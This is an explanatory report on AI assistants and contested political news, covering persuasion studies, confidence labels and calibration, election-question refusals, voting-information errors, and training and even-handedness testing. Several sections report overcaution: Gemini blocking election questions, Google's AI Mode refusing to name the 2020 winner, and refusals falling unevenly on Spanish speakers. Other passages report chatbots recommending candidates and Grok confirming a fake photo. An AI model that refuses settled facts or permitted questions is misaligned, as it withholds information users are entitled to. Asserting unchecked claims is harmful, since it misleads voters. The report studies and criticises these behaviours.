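People may react differently to a chatbot they think is on the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

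| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| Mild warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 |
| Strong warning of bias towards the other party | 0.86 |

The strong warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. It also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

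In the conversations, people who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued harder, but on average they still moved well towards the economists' view. Under Nyhan and Reifler's explanation of backfire, arguing back should have made them more convinced of their original belief. Arguing back seems to weaken the effect of evidence without reversing it.

This trial supports side-by-side answers only indirectly. A company can't stop politicians from calling its assistant biased, but it can avoid confirming the charge. If supporters of Eastbrook's cut first see a fair account of their own case, they may be more willing to accept the insurance figures that follow. That is a guess, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot always argued for one side, and they varied what people had heard about the chatbot rather than how it answered.

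### How long do the effects last?

The effects of a single conversation or correction usually fade. When Kim and colleagues questioned 1,627 of their participants again at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth between the groups had disappeared. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the improvement in people's feelings about their opponents was gone after two weeks. Devil's advocates became slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives between the sessions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis and treat the result as something to explore in future work. Most of the changes among Fox viewers also faded after the payments stopped and they went back to their usual channel.

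The effect of even unusually strong evidence can fade. In April 2011, President Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. Nyhan recounts that more Americans then believed he was born in the country, but that by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level.

He thinks false beliefs last mainly because people keep hearing them from politicians and media they trust, and rarely see corrections. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Assistants have an advantage because they can include the correction when they answer a person's question.

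But the Eastbrook resident may read the insurance figures once and hear about the online form from friends every week. If the resident asks about burglaries again a month later, the assistant should repeat the figures, even if its memory of past conversations shows that it has already given them.

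## Do confidence labels help readers?

If the assistant repeats the insurance figures, the Eastbrook resident has the evidence against the online-form theory but still has to judge how strong it is. With a confidence label, the assistant makes that judgement for them and gives it as a word or a number. Many readers could use the help, since only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to determine what is true, according to the Pew Research Center.

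Labels such as "probably true" and "70%" apply to a single claim, while a reliability rating, such as 15 out of 100, applies to everything a source publishes. The small-print disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes is the same under every answer, so it can't help anyone tell Eastbrook's budget figure, which is certain, from the online-form theory, which is probably wrong.

### What does "70%" mean?

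An assistant is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 70% of the claims it labels 70% should be true, so a single false one doesn't show that the label was wrong.

Researchers often score stated probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

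Suppose two assistants label five claims about Eastbrook, and reporters later establish which were true (everything here is invented):

| Claim | Outcome | Calibrated assistant | Squared error | Overconfident assistant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor voted for the cut | True | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| The crisis teams took over 3,000 calls | True | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
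| A police station will close this year | True | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| The police chief has offered to resign | False | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| The state is investigating the budget | False | 20% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.49 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.14** | | **0.26** |

The calibrated assistant's probabilities add up to 3, the number of claims that were true, while the overconfident assistant's add up to 4.5. The overconfident assistant scored better on the three true claims, but it scored so badly on the two false ones that it would have done better overall by giving every claim 50%.

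Calibration alone isn't enough. An assistant that labelled all five claims 60% would have been right about the total, but the resident couldn't have told which three to believe. The Brier score, where 0 is perfect, penalises this too, giving those labels 0.24. It also favours honest labels. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, labelling it 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while labelling it 90% gives 0.25.

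A real test needs far more than five claims, each with a known answer. This is a serious limit for contested news, where the answer may never be known. If researchers can't establish whether the police cut caused some of the burglaries, they can't check whether "about 50%" was a good label.

### Are today's models calibrated?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models were well calibrated when they chose among listed answers, but it tested the probabilities that models compute internally, which readers don't see. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models, like people, are on average more confident than they are accurate.

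Models vary widely around the averages. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked each model how likely its answer was to be right. Lower scores are better, and picking one of the four options at random and saying 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline.

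Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, so readers would have learned little more from its labels than "no idea" or "almost certain". Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same company. Companies have since released stronger models, but a newer model won't necessarily score better, since Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest at the time.

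None of this shows how well models would label their confidence in answers about the news. The *ConfidenceBench* questions included arithmetic, the fifth word of a book chapter and the colour of a kiosk in Madrid. Suzgun and colleagues tested models on same-day BBC stories and recorded whether the answers were right, but not how confident the models were.

Their results still give some reason to worry. In about a third of the errors, the model answered from a source with different details, and nothing in that source would have given it reason to lower its confidence. Citations weren't a good substitute for a label either. Gemini 3 Pro cited a source less often than GPT-5 (in 84.7% of its answers, compared with 97.8%) but was right more often (93.7%, compared with 85.0%).

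A label may also depend on how a story is written. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) finds that rewriting an article's style worsens the calibration of models that judge whether news is real or fake. If assistants have the same weakness, a well-written rumour could get a higher confidence label than a badly written true report.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

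Journalists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people.

One experiment used a contested subject, migration to the UK. Participants read a made-up news article reporting that 101,000 more people had come from the EU than had left in 2017. Some versions added a range (68,000 to 132,000), and another said only that the exact figure "could be higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 3.90 when the article mentioned no uncertainty and 3.28 when it included the vague sentence. The range didn't significantly reduce trust.

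Across the four online experiments, a vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and a range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence lowered trust in the number's source by 0.21, while the range hardly lowered it at all. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers rated an article about unemployment on the live BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but didn't reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

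People who favoured immigration trusted the migration figures more than people who opposed it, whichever version they read. But both groups reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. This suggests that an assistant can admit uncertainty about a contested number without losing more trust from one side than the other.

Readers may have been partly right to trust the vague sentence less, because it didn't say how far off the number could be. If a statistician estimated that Eastbrook's cut caused between zero and 200 extra burglaries, an assistant should give that range instead of saying the effect is uncertain.

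These results give some reason to doubt OpenAI's rule that its models should express uncertainty in words unless a user asks for percentages. But they don't refute it, because a range around a statistic is different from the probability that a claim is true. Few readers have trouble with "between 3.7% and 4.1%", but they may ask where the number in "70% likely to be true" came from.

### Do readers rely on the right answers?

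Losing some trust is good if readers lose it in answers that are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some of them, half the answers began with a hedge, either "I'm not sure, but" or a more general phrase such as "It's not clear, but".

| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
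|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

The hedge "I'm not sure, but" made people more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The general phrase had a smaller effect that could have been chance. But even with "I'm not sure, but", people were far more likely to be misled by a wrong answer than people who had no AI. That hedge also made them less keen to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges).

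The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more careful in general. That helps when half the answers are wrong, but random hedges would help less, and might do harm, in an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

Participants also interpreted the two phrases differently. Those who saw the general phrase were more likely to think the question was hard or the sources conflicted (51.5% versus 41.3%), while those who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% versus 7.4%). For the cause of Eastbrook's burglaries, "It's unclear" is the better wording because nobody knows the answer, and "I'm not sure" could lead the resident to look for someone who does.

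Hedges should help more if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, using random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in at least 74% of pairs. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate in only about 59% or 60% of pairs, not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

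When the wording matched the model's confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), readers became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The evidence is indirect because participants saw all three wordings at random, and the researchers later picked out the cases where the wording happened to match. Readers' own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

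Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was correct. An assistant that gives both sides' arguments and a weight-of-evidence statement may therefore seem more certain than it should, just because its answer is long.

*Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) found less promise in matching. It tested whether rewriting a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain would help people spot errors, and concluded that the method wasn't useful, because models often have high confidence in wrong answers. Both findings can be true, since good wording can tell readers when a model's confidence is low but can't alert them to errors made with high confidence.

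Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |

A writer who swaps "pretty sure" for "pretty confident" just to avoid repetition would raise reliance by 32 percentage points. Numbers avoid this problem, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much. A sensible compromise is a short list of words with fixed meanings. The United Nations' climate panel, for example, uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%.

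### What happens to claims without a label?

A warning on one claim can make the claims around it look more reliable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one version, half the false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. The tags made people believe those headlines slightly less, but people believed all the untagged headlines slightly more, including the other six false ones. The increase was about a third as large as the decrease.

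A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a much more obvious stamp and asked which headlines people would consider sharing:

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | – |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | – |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed that effect, because readers could see that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

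It made sense for readers to trust the unstamped headlines more, because 12 of the 16 false headlines were stamped and 16 of the 20 left unstamped were true. The stamps also did more good than harm. Three-quarters of the false headlines had one, so the average willingness to share a false headline fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If the two effects stayed the same size, the stamps would do net harm only when they covered less than about a third of the false headlines. But readers would probably infer less from a missing stamp if stamps were rare.

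An assistant faces the same problem within a single paragraph. If it writes about Eastbrook and marks only the online-form theory as doubtful, the resident may assume that it has checked everything else, including a claim that the cut caused the rise. The assistant should either label every important claim or say which ones it hasn't been able to check.

### Who rates the sources?

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". NewsGuard both supplies the scores and displays them, using a $4.95-a-month browser extension that adds a score next to each source the chatbot cites. People without the extension see no ratings. The announcement doesn't mention any role for OpenAI or Google, though its wording could suggest a partnership.

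In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings. NewsGuard's extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100 with a warning to use "maximum caution". In its own audit, NewsGuard also found chatbots citing partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. Labels like this would help there too, since readers can't easily recognise these sites by name.

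A source rating is still only a rough guide to any one claim. TASS may quote a Russian minister exactly, and a newspaper with a perfect score can make a mistake. Reliable newspapers can also be slanted, so those that published the two opposing accounts of Eastbrook's budget cut could both deserve high scores.

Critics also say the raters take sides. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, a Republican who became chair of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". In response to such doubts, NewsGuard points to the nine "apolitical" criteria it applies to every outlet. One of its two founders, Gordon Crovitz, used to publish the Wall Street Journal.

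The better way to test whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair would be to have conservative and liberal reviewers apply its criteria to the same articles, with the outlets' names removed, and check whether their scores are similar. The accusation and the founders' careers can't settle the question. Nor can comparing the average scores of left-wing and right-wing sites, because one side's sites may publish more false stories.

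A biased rating does less damage as a label than as a filter, because readers can still open a low-rated source and disagree with the rating. NewsGuard's own chatbot uses ratings as a filter. It draws only on publishers that NewsGuard rates as reliable, so its readers never see what the ratings excluded. According to Pew Research Center, NewsGuard says it will share revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites, which gives publishers a financial as well as a reputational reason to want a good rating.

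### Where do labels stop working?

A value judgement has no probability of being true, so a confidence label on one can only confuse readers. If an assistant labelled "The crisis teams are worth the money" 60%, a reader might take that as the share of residents who agree, the chance that the teams save money, or the assistant's own opinion. The first two are matters of fact, which the assistant can state and label separately.

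Breaking news poses a different problem because the evidence keeps changing. Suppose a fire damages the crisis teams' office. At noon, police say they suspect arson, and an assistant puts the chance of arson at 70%. At two o'clock, investigators find a faulty heater, and the assistant lowers it to 10%. Both labels could be reasonable given the evidence at the time. But a resident who asked only at noon still has the 70% estimate, and may have sent a screenshot of it to friends.

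Current models may not even lower the number properly. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, note that models tend to answer even when they have too little evidence. In tests on medical diagnosis and multi-step reasoning questions, their training method made models' confidence respond to the amount and content of the evidence, and cut Brier scores by up to 60%. News is messier, because ten articles about the fire may all repeat one police statement, and a model that counts them as ten pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

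In the first hours of a story, an assistant can say who has confirmed what, and when, instead of giving a confidence label such as "70%". For example, it could write: "As of noon, police suspect arson, but fire investigators have not announced a cause." Because that sentence gives the time, it will still be accurate in the evening, when the percentage may be out of date.

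## When should an assistant decline to answer?

An assistant declines part of a question when it reports that police suspect arson but won't say how likely arson is. People call many such choices "refusal", whether the reader loses almost nothing or gets no answer at all.

### What counts as a refusal?

Suppose Eastbrook will soon elect a new council, and the resident asks an assistant about the police cut and the vote. The assistant could decline, saying that it doesn't discuss local politics. The resident then wouldn't learn even the facts that both camps accept.

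A reticent assistant compares the candidates' plans for policing without saying whose are better. The resident loses only the assistant's opinion, and the assistant has no stake in how Eastbrook is run.

The assistant could also decline to answer in the format requested. If the resident demands a yes or no on whether the cut caused the rise in burglaries, it could reply in two sentences that the figures aren't enough to tell. That would still answer the question, and more accurately than a yes or no.

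Finally, the assistant could refer the resident to an official source, such as the city clerk's website for the registration deadline. Adding a link to a full answer does no harm, but an assistant that gives only the link is politely declining the topic.

### How did Google limit election questions?

Google tried a broad refusal in 2024. Field reported in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* that Google had begun limiting election questions in the United States and India "out of an abundance of caution". When people asked about the race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024).

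Before that year's US election, Google extended the limits to several other products, including the AI summaries in search results. It explained that voters need current information and that the technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks". That is a good reason for caution about an hour-old result, but a weaker one for withholding how a senator voted ten years ago.

Google has since relaxed the limits. By June 2026, Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, were answering election questions, while the default search page still left out AI-written text, according to a quick test in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026). In September, Google vice president Richardson (2026) announced tools for Search and the Gemini app in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. The tools show live results from the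 Associated Press, as well as polling places and registration deadlines from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting information.

### How often do assistants get voting rules wrong?

The case for sending people elsewhere is strongest when they ask about undisputed facts. If an assistant gives the Eastbrook resident the wrong registration deadline, the resident may lose their vote, and a correction the next day won't restore it.

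*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers asked the tools common questions, drawn from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about 63 close races. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. About 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

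Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Across all the questions, including those on candidates' policies and controversies, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The two measures may not be equally strict, but a company that blocks political questions and lets its assistant freely answer practical ones about voting may be restricting the wrong questions.

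An earlier study produced a higher figure because it also counted incomplete answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Election officials have also noticed that voters are asking AI about voting. *Should you ask AI about voting?* (ABC News, 2026) found officials cautious, though some saw an opportunity.

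*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) includes the companies' replies to the October test. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version, which weakens that defence. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

When people ask about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots on Claude's website, Claude answers the question and Anthropic adds a banner. For the US midterms, the banner pointed them to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works. Anthropic also tested whether two Claude models searched the web when asked about the midterms, and they did 92% and 95% of the time. These figures don't show that the answers were right, because a search can turn up a page with last year's deadline.

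OpenAI also uses data from Democracy Works, but Bernard reports that the data serves as a source for ChatGPT's answers. That may help people who never click on banners. ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude in the October test, though the test can't show whether the partnership was the reason.

Replacing the answer with a link may not be safer. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to register. At the test's average rate, 59 of them would get an answer that could keep them from voting. A bare link would protect those 59, but it would do more harm than the answers if more than 59 other people didn't follow it and missed the deadline. The Reuters Institute found that fewer than half of the people who use chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the sources. People who want to vote have a better reason to click, so a smaller share of them would probably skip the link. The safest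 reply is to give the date, name the official page it came from and tell the reader to confirm it there.

### Should an assistant say whom to vote for?

Public bodies have also warned people against asking chatbots which party to choose. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match people's views to parties' positions. According to the authority's *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

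The two parties were the far-right Freedom Party and the Labour–Green Left alliance. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) noted that they were polling at 20% and 16%, in a country with 15 parties in parliament. But a voting tool should be judged by how well it reflects one person's views, not the parties' popularity. The more damaging finding is that the chatbots often recommended these parties even to users whose stated preferences didn't match them. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the authority called the bias clear but not deliberate.

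Younger people seem more open to such advice. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for it, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court barred chatbots from recommending votes, favouring candidates or prioritising information about particular ones, according to Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*. Weeks later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok still ranked candidates when journalists asked for the best ones, AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported. One of ChatGPT's top two choices had already ruled out running.

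OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT "not to favour candidates". The court's rule includes no specific penalty, and lawyers doubted that Brazil could easily enforce it against foreign companies. In August, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reported that a study by the organisation Eko had again found chatbots making errors about the election and even suggesting candidates.

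The Dutch objection is mainly about accuracy, so a chatbot that matched people to parties as well as StemWijzer does would resolve much of it. Brazil's ban would apply even to a chatbot that matched people perfectly. A reasonable argument for this stricter rule is that a small political bias is hard to notice when one model repeats it to millions of people in private.

An assistant can obey a ban on recommending candidates and still explain every candidate's programme. The Princeton audit suggests that companies can achieve this, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. The Brazilian rule about giving priority to some candidates is vaguer. Answering a voter's question about one candidate might count as giving that candidate priority, so a nervous company might have its assistant decline to discuss candidates at all.

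### What went wrong with the 2020 election?

Six days before the 2026 midterms, people noticed that Google's AI Mode would name the winners of the 2016 and 2024 US presidential elections but not the winner in 2020. When Katz (2026) asked about 2020 for *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, AI Mode pointed to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. The Gemini app named Joe Biden and gave the vote totals.

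*Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Google blamed a "technical gap" for the refusal. The company said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. The check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner again by that evening.

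The explanation is plausible. One of the first screenshots showed AI Mode declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. But Molloy (2026) points out in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that AI Mode answered normally for people connecting from several other countries, a difference Google didn't explain. Molloy's best guess is that AI Mode referred people elsewhere when it couldn't check the answer, though only Google can confirm that.

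Critics assumed a political motive. A newspaper writer asked whether Gemini was trying to win a Republican primary, and another writer called the behaviour a "political intervention". These were a few people who chose to post on social media, so their reactions may not be typical of most users. Google had also recently adopted Trump's new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario on its US maps, which made a political motive easy to suspect. But AI Mode gave no reason for declining, so people had to guess. An explanation such as "I couldn't check this result against my usual sources" would have sounded strange for a six-year-old election, but people would have been less likely to mistake the refusal for a favour to the president.

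### Can equal silence favour one side?

According to Molloy, AI Mode declined to say whether Biden had won in 2020 or whether Trump had. That treats the two men alike, even though Trump still claims that rigging cost him the election and courts have repeatedly rejected that claim. Someone who gets a plain answer for 2016 and 2024, but is referred to a government website for 2020, could easily conclude that the 2020 result is in doubt. The refusal has the same effect as false balance, even though it presents neither side's case.

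Refusals can also affect some sources more than others, as with the right-wing sites that the AI browsers wouldn't summarise. They can affect readers unevenly too. Gardner reports that in the October voting test, 32% of the answers to questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. These figures don't separate deliberate refusals from breakdowns, but in either case a voter who asks about a deadline doesn't get an answer. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so a referral often led to a page that the voter might not be able to read.

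OpenAI and Anthropic both treat some refusals as bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists refusals as one of five kinds of bias, alongside faults such as one-sided coverage, but counts only those without a valid justification under the company's own rules. OpenAI found that such refusals were rare. Anthropic also measures refusals, and argues that a model that won't engage with some arguments fails to respect users' independence.

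Bernard doubts that declining a topic is a sign of political bias, unless one sees it through partisan arguments about censorship. The objection is partly right. An assistant that declines 10 of every 100 requests from each side is unhelpful but shows no obvious tilt. One that declines 8 of every 100 conservative requests and no liberal ones is far more biased, but a total count of refusals would make it look less so. The 2020 case shows that even equal counts can favor one side, because silence about a settled fact helps whoever disputes it.

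### Are the other sources any better?

Gemini's 2024 refusals sent people to Google Search, which may not have given them more accurate answers. Chatbots did at least as well as search engines in tests by AISI and by NPR and NewsGuard. Those tests used later chatbots than the 2024 Gemini, though, so Google's caution may have made more sense then.

An official page is better for a deadline or a certified result, because the office that publishes it sets the deadline or certifies the count. It is much less suitable for a dispute about the government itself. Eastbrook's budget office can tell the resident how much the council cut from the police, but it works for the council that made the cut. If an assistant sends the resident there to find out whether the cut worked, it has chosen one side's account while appearing neutral.

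### Which refusals are defensible, and when?

| What the assistant declines | Defensible | Hard to defend |
|---|---|---|
| The whole topic | Almost never for contested news | When it withholds facts that both sides accept |
| Its own opinion | Value disputes and choices between candidates | When the evidence clearly favours one factual claim |
| A yes-or-no answer | Unresolved causes and value disputes | Settled facts, such as whether Eastbrook's budget fell |
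| An answer it replaces with an official link | Voting rules and new results that it can't confirm | Old results, and disputes about the official body itself |

Timing matters most for facts that will soon be settled. In March 2026, AFP's fact-checkers found that a picture of the Brazilian presidential candidate Flavio Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation was fake. Grok had told users it was real and supplied a date for the meeting. It would have been far better for Grok to say that it couldn't verify the picture. By the same reasoning, Anthropic instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny recent events it can't check.

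An assistant can decline a verdict in the first hours without going silent. On the night of Eastbrook's council election, it might write:

> As of 10 p.m., the city has counted about half the votes, and the challenger leads by 200. I can't tell you who won yet. The city clerk is posting updated counts online.

The resident gets the facts, the time and a place to look next. The same reply would be a failure a week later, so the company should decide in advance when the caution ends. Once the clerk certifies the result, the assistant should name the winner, even if the loser still disputes it.

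## How can the behaviour be trained and tested?

Companies can use written instructions or training to make an assistant hold back from naming a winner on election night and then name the certified winner a week later. They also need to test whether it does so. The tests they have published mostly measure whether an assistant treats two political sides alike, and reveal much less about whether either side gets an accurate answer.

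### What can a system prompt do?

A system prompt changes an assistant's behaviour without changing the model, so a company can correct faults quickly. The company's software places the prompt ahead of the resident's question, and the model reads both as one text. If Claude kept describing Eastbrook's online-form theory as a toss-up, Anthropic could add a line to the prompt about weighing local evidence, and the next person to ask might get a better answer.

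A system prompt can have a large effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example from another sensitive subject. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one from Claude's website. The margins of error (14 and 7 points, respectively) were too small to explain the gap.

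Because Anthropic's prompt doesn't apply to chatbots that other businesses build on Claude, the company also needs to know how the model behaves without it.

### How does character training work?

Training builds a habit into the model itself. Anthropic uses a method it calls character training. It writes down traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that fit them.

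*Claude's Character*, a June 2024 post by Anthropic, describes the steps. Claude writes messages that a user might send on subjects related to a trait. It then writes several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they fit its character. Anthropic uses the rankings to train a preference model, which learns to predict which answers fit best. In reinforcement learning, a model like this usually scores the assistant's new answers, and the training software adjusts the assistant's parameters slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many repetitions, the assistant tends to answer that way even when no prompt tells it to.

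One trait is to "avoid taking strong partisan stances" on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. This suits the question of whether Eastbrook's crisis teams are worth the money. A riskier trait covers topics that might involve biases. It states that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives" and that Claude should present objective data "without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset".

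Suppose a supporter of the police cut asks whether the online form explains the rise in burglaries, and the model writes two answers. Both report that insurance claims rose by 11%, but only the second adds that the form therefore probably explains little. The second is more useful, since Koehler's experiments suggest that people can misjudge the balance of opinion even when they see the numbers. But a grader that applied the trait literally would score the first higher, because the second tells the supporter that one of their beliefs is probably wrong. A model trained on those scores would learn to leave out the conclusion.

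Whether that happens depends on what else Anthropic rewards. Claude's constitution warns against false balance, and the company revises its traits regularly, so it may have trained newer models on different ones. The published list doesn't include each trait's weight. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting the traits about persuasion to value disputes and adding one to counter them, such as "When the evidence favours one side's factual claim, I say so, whoever is asking."

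### How does Anthropic test for even-handedness?

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test gives a model two requests for the same kind of help, from opposing political sides, and compares the answers. For Eastbrook, one request might be for an essay arguing that the council was right to cut the police budget, and the other for an essay arguing that it was wrong.

The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out at one pair per combination. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation published with the test, describes the tasks as common ways people might ask Claude for help. They include requests for a persuasive essay, the research behind a position, an opinion or a funny story.

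An AI grader then scores the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get helpful answers of similar depth, with evidence of similar strength. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledge the other side, for instance in a sentence that begins with "However".
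- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Anthropic first published results from this automated version in November 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
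| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

Small differences in this table mean little because, as the last column shows, Anthropic's prompt told Claude to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instruction. Anthropic used the other companies' prompts where they were public, and warned that differences in configuration could affect the results.

The models ranked differently on the other two measures. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 34% for Grok and 31% for Llama. Llama refused most often (9%), Grok almost never refused, and the two Claude models refused 3% and 5% of the time.

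Claude's scores have since risen. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, the number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to 23. The improvement came in humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, which have little to do with answering questions about the news.

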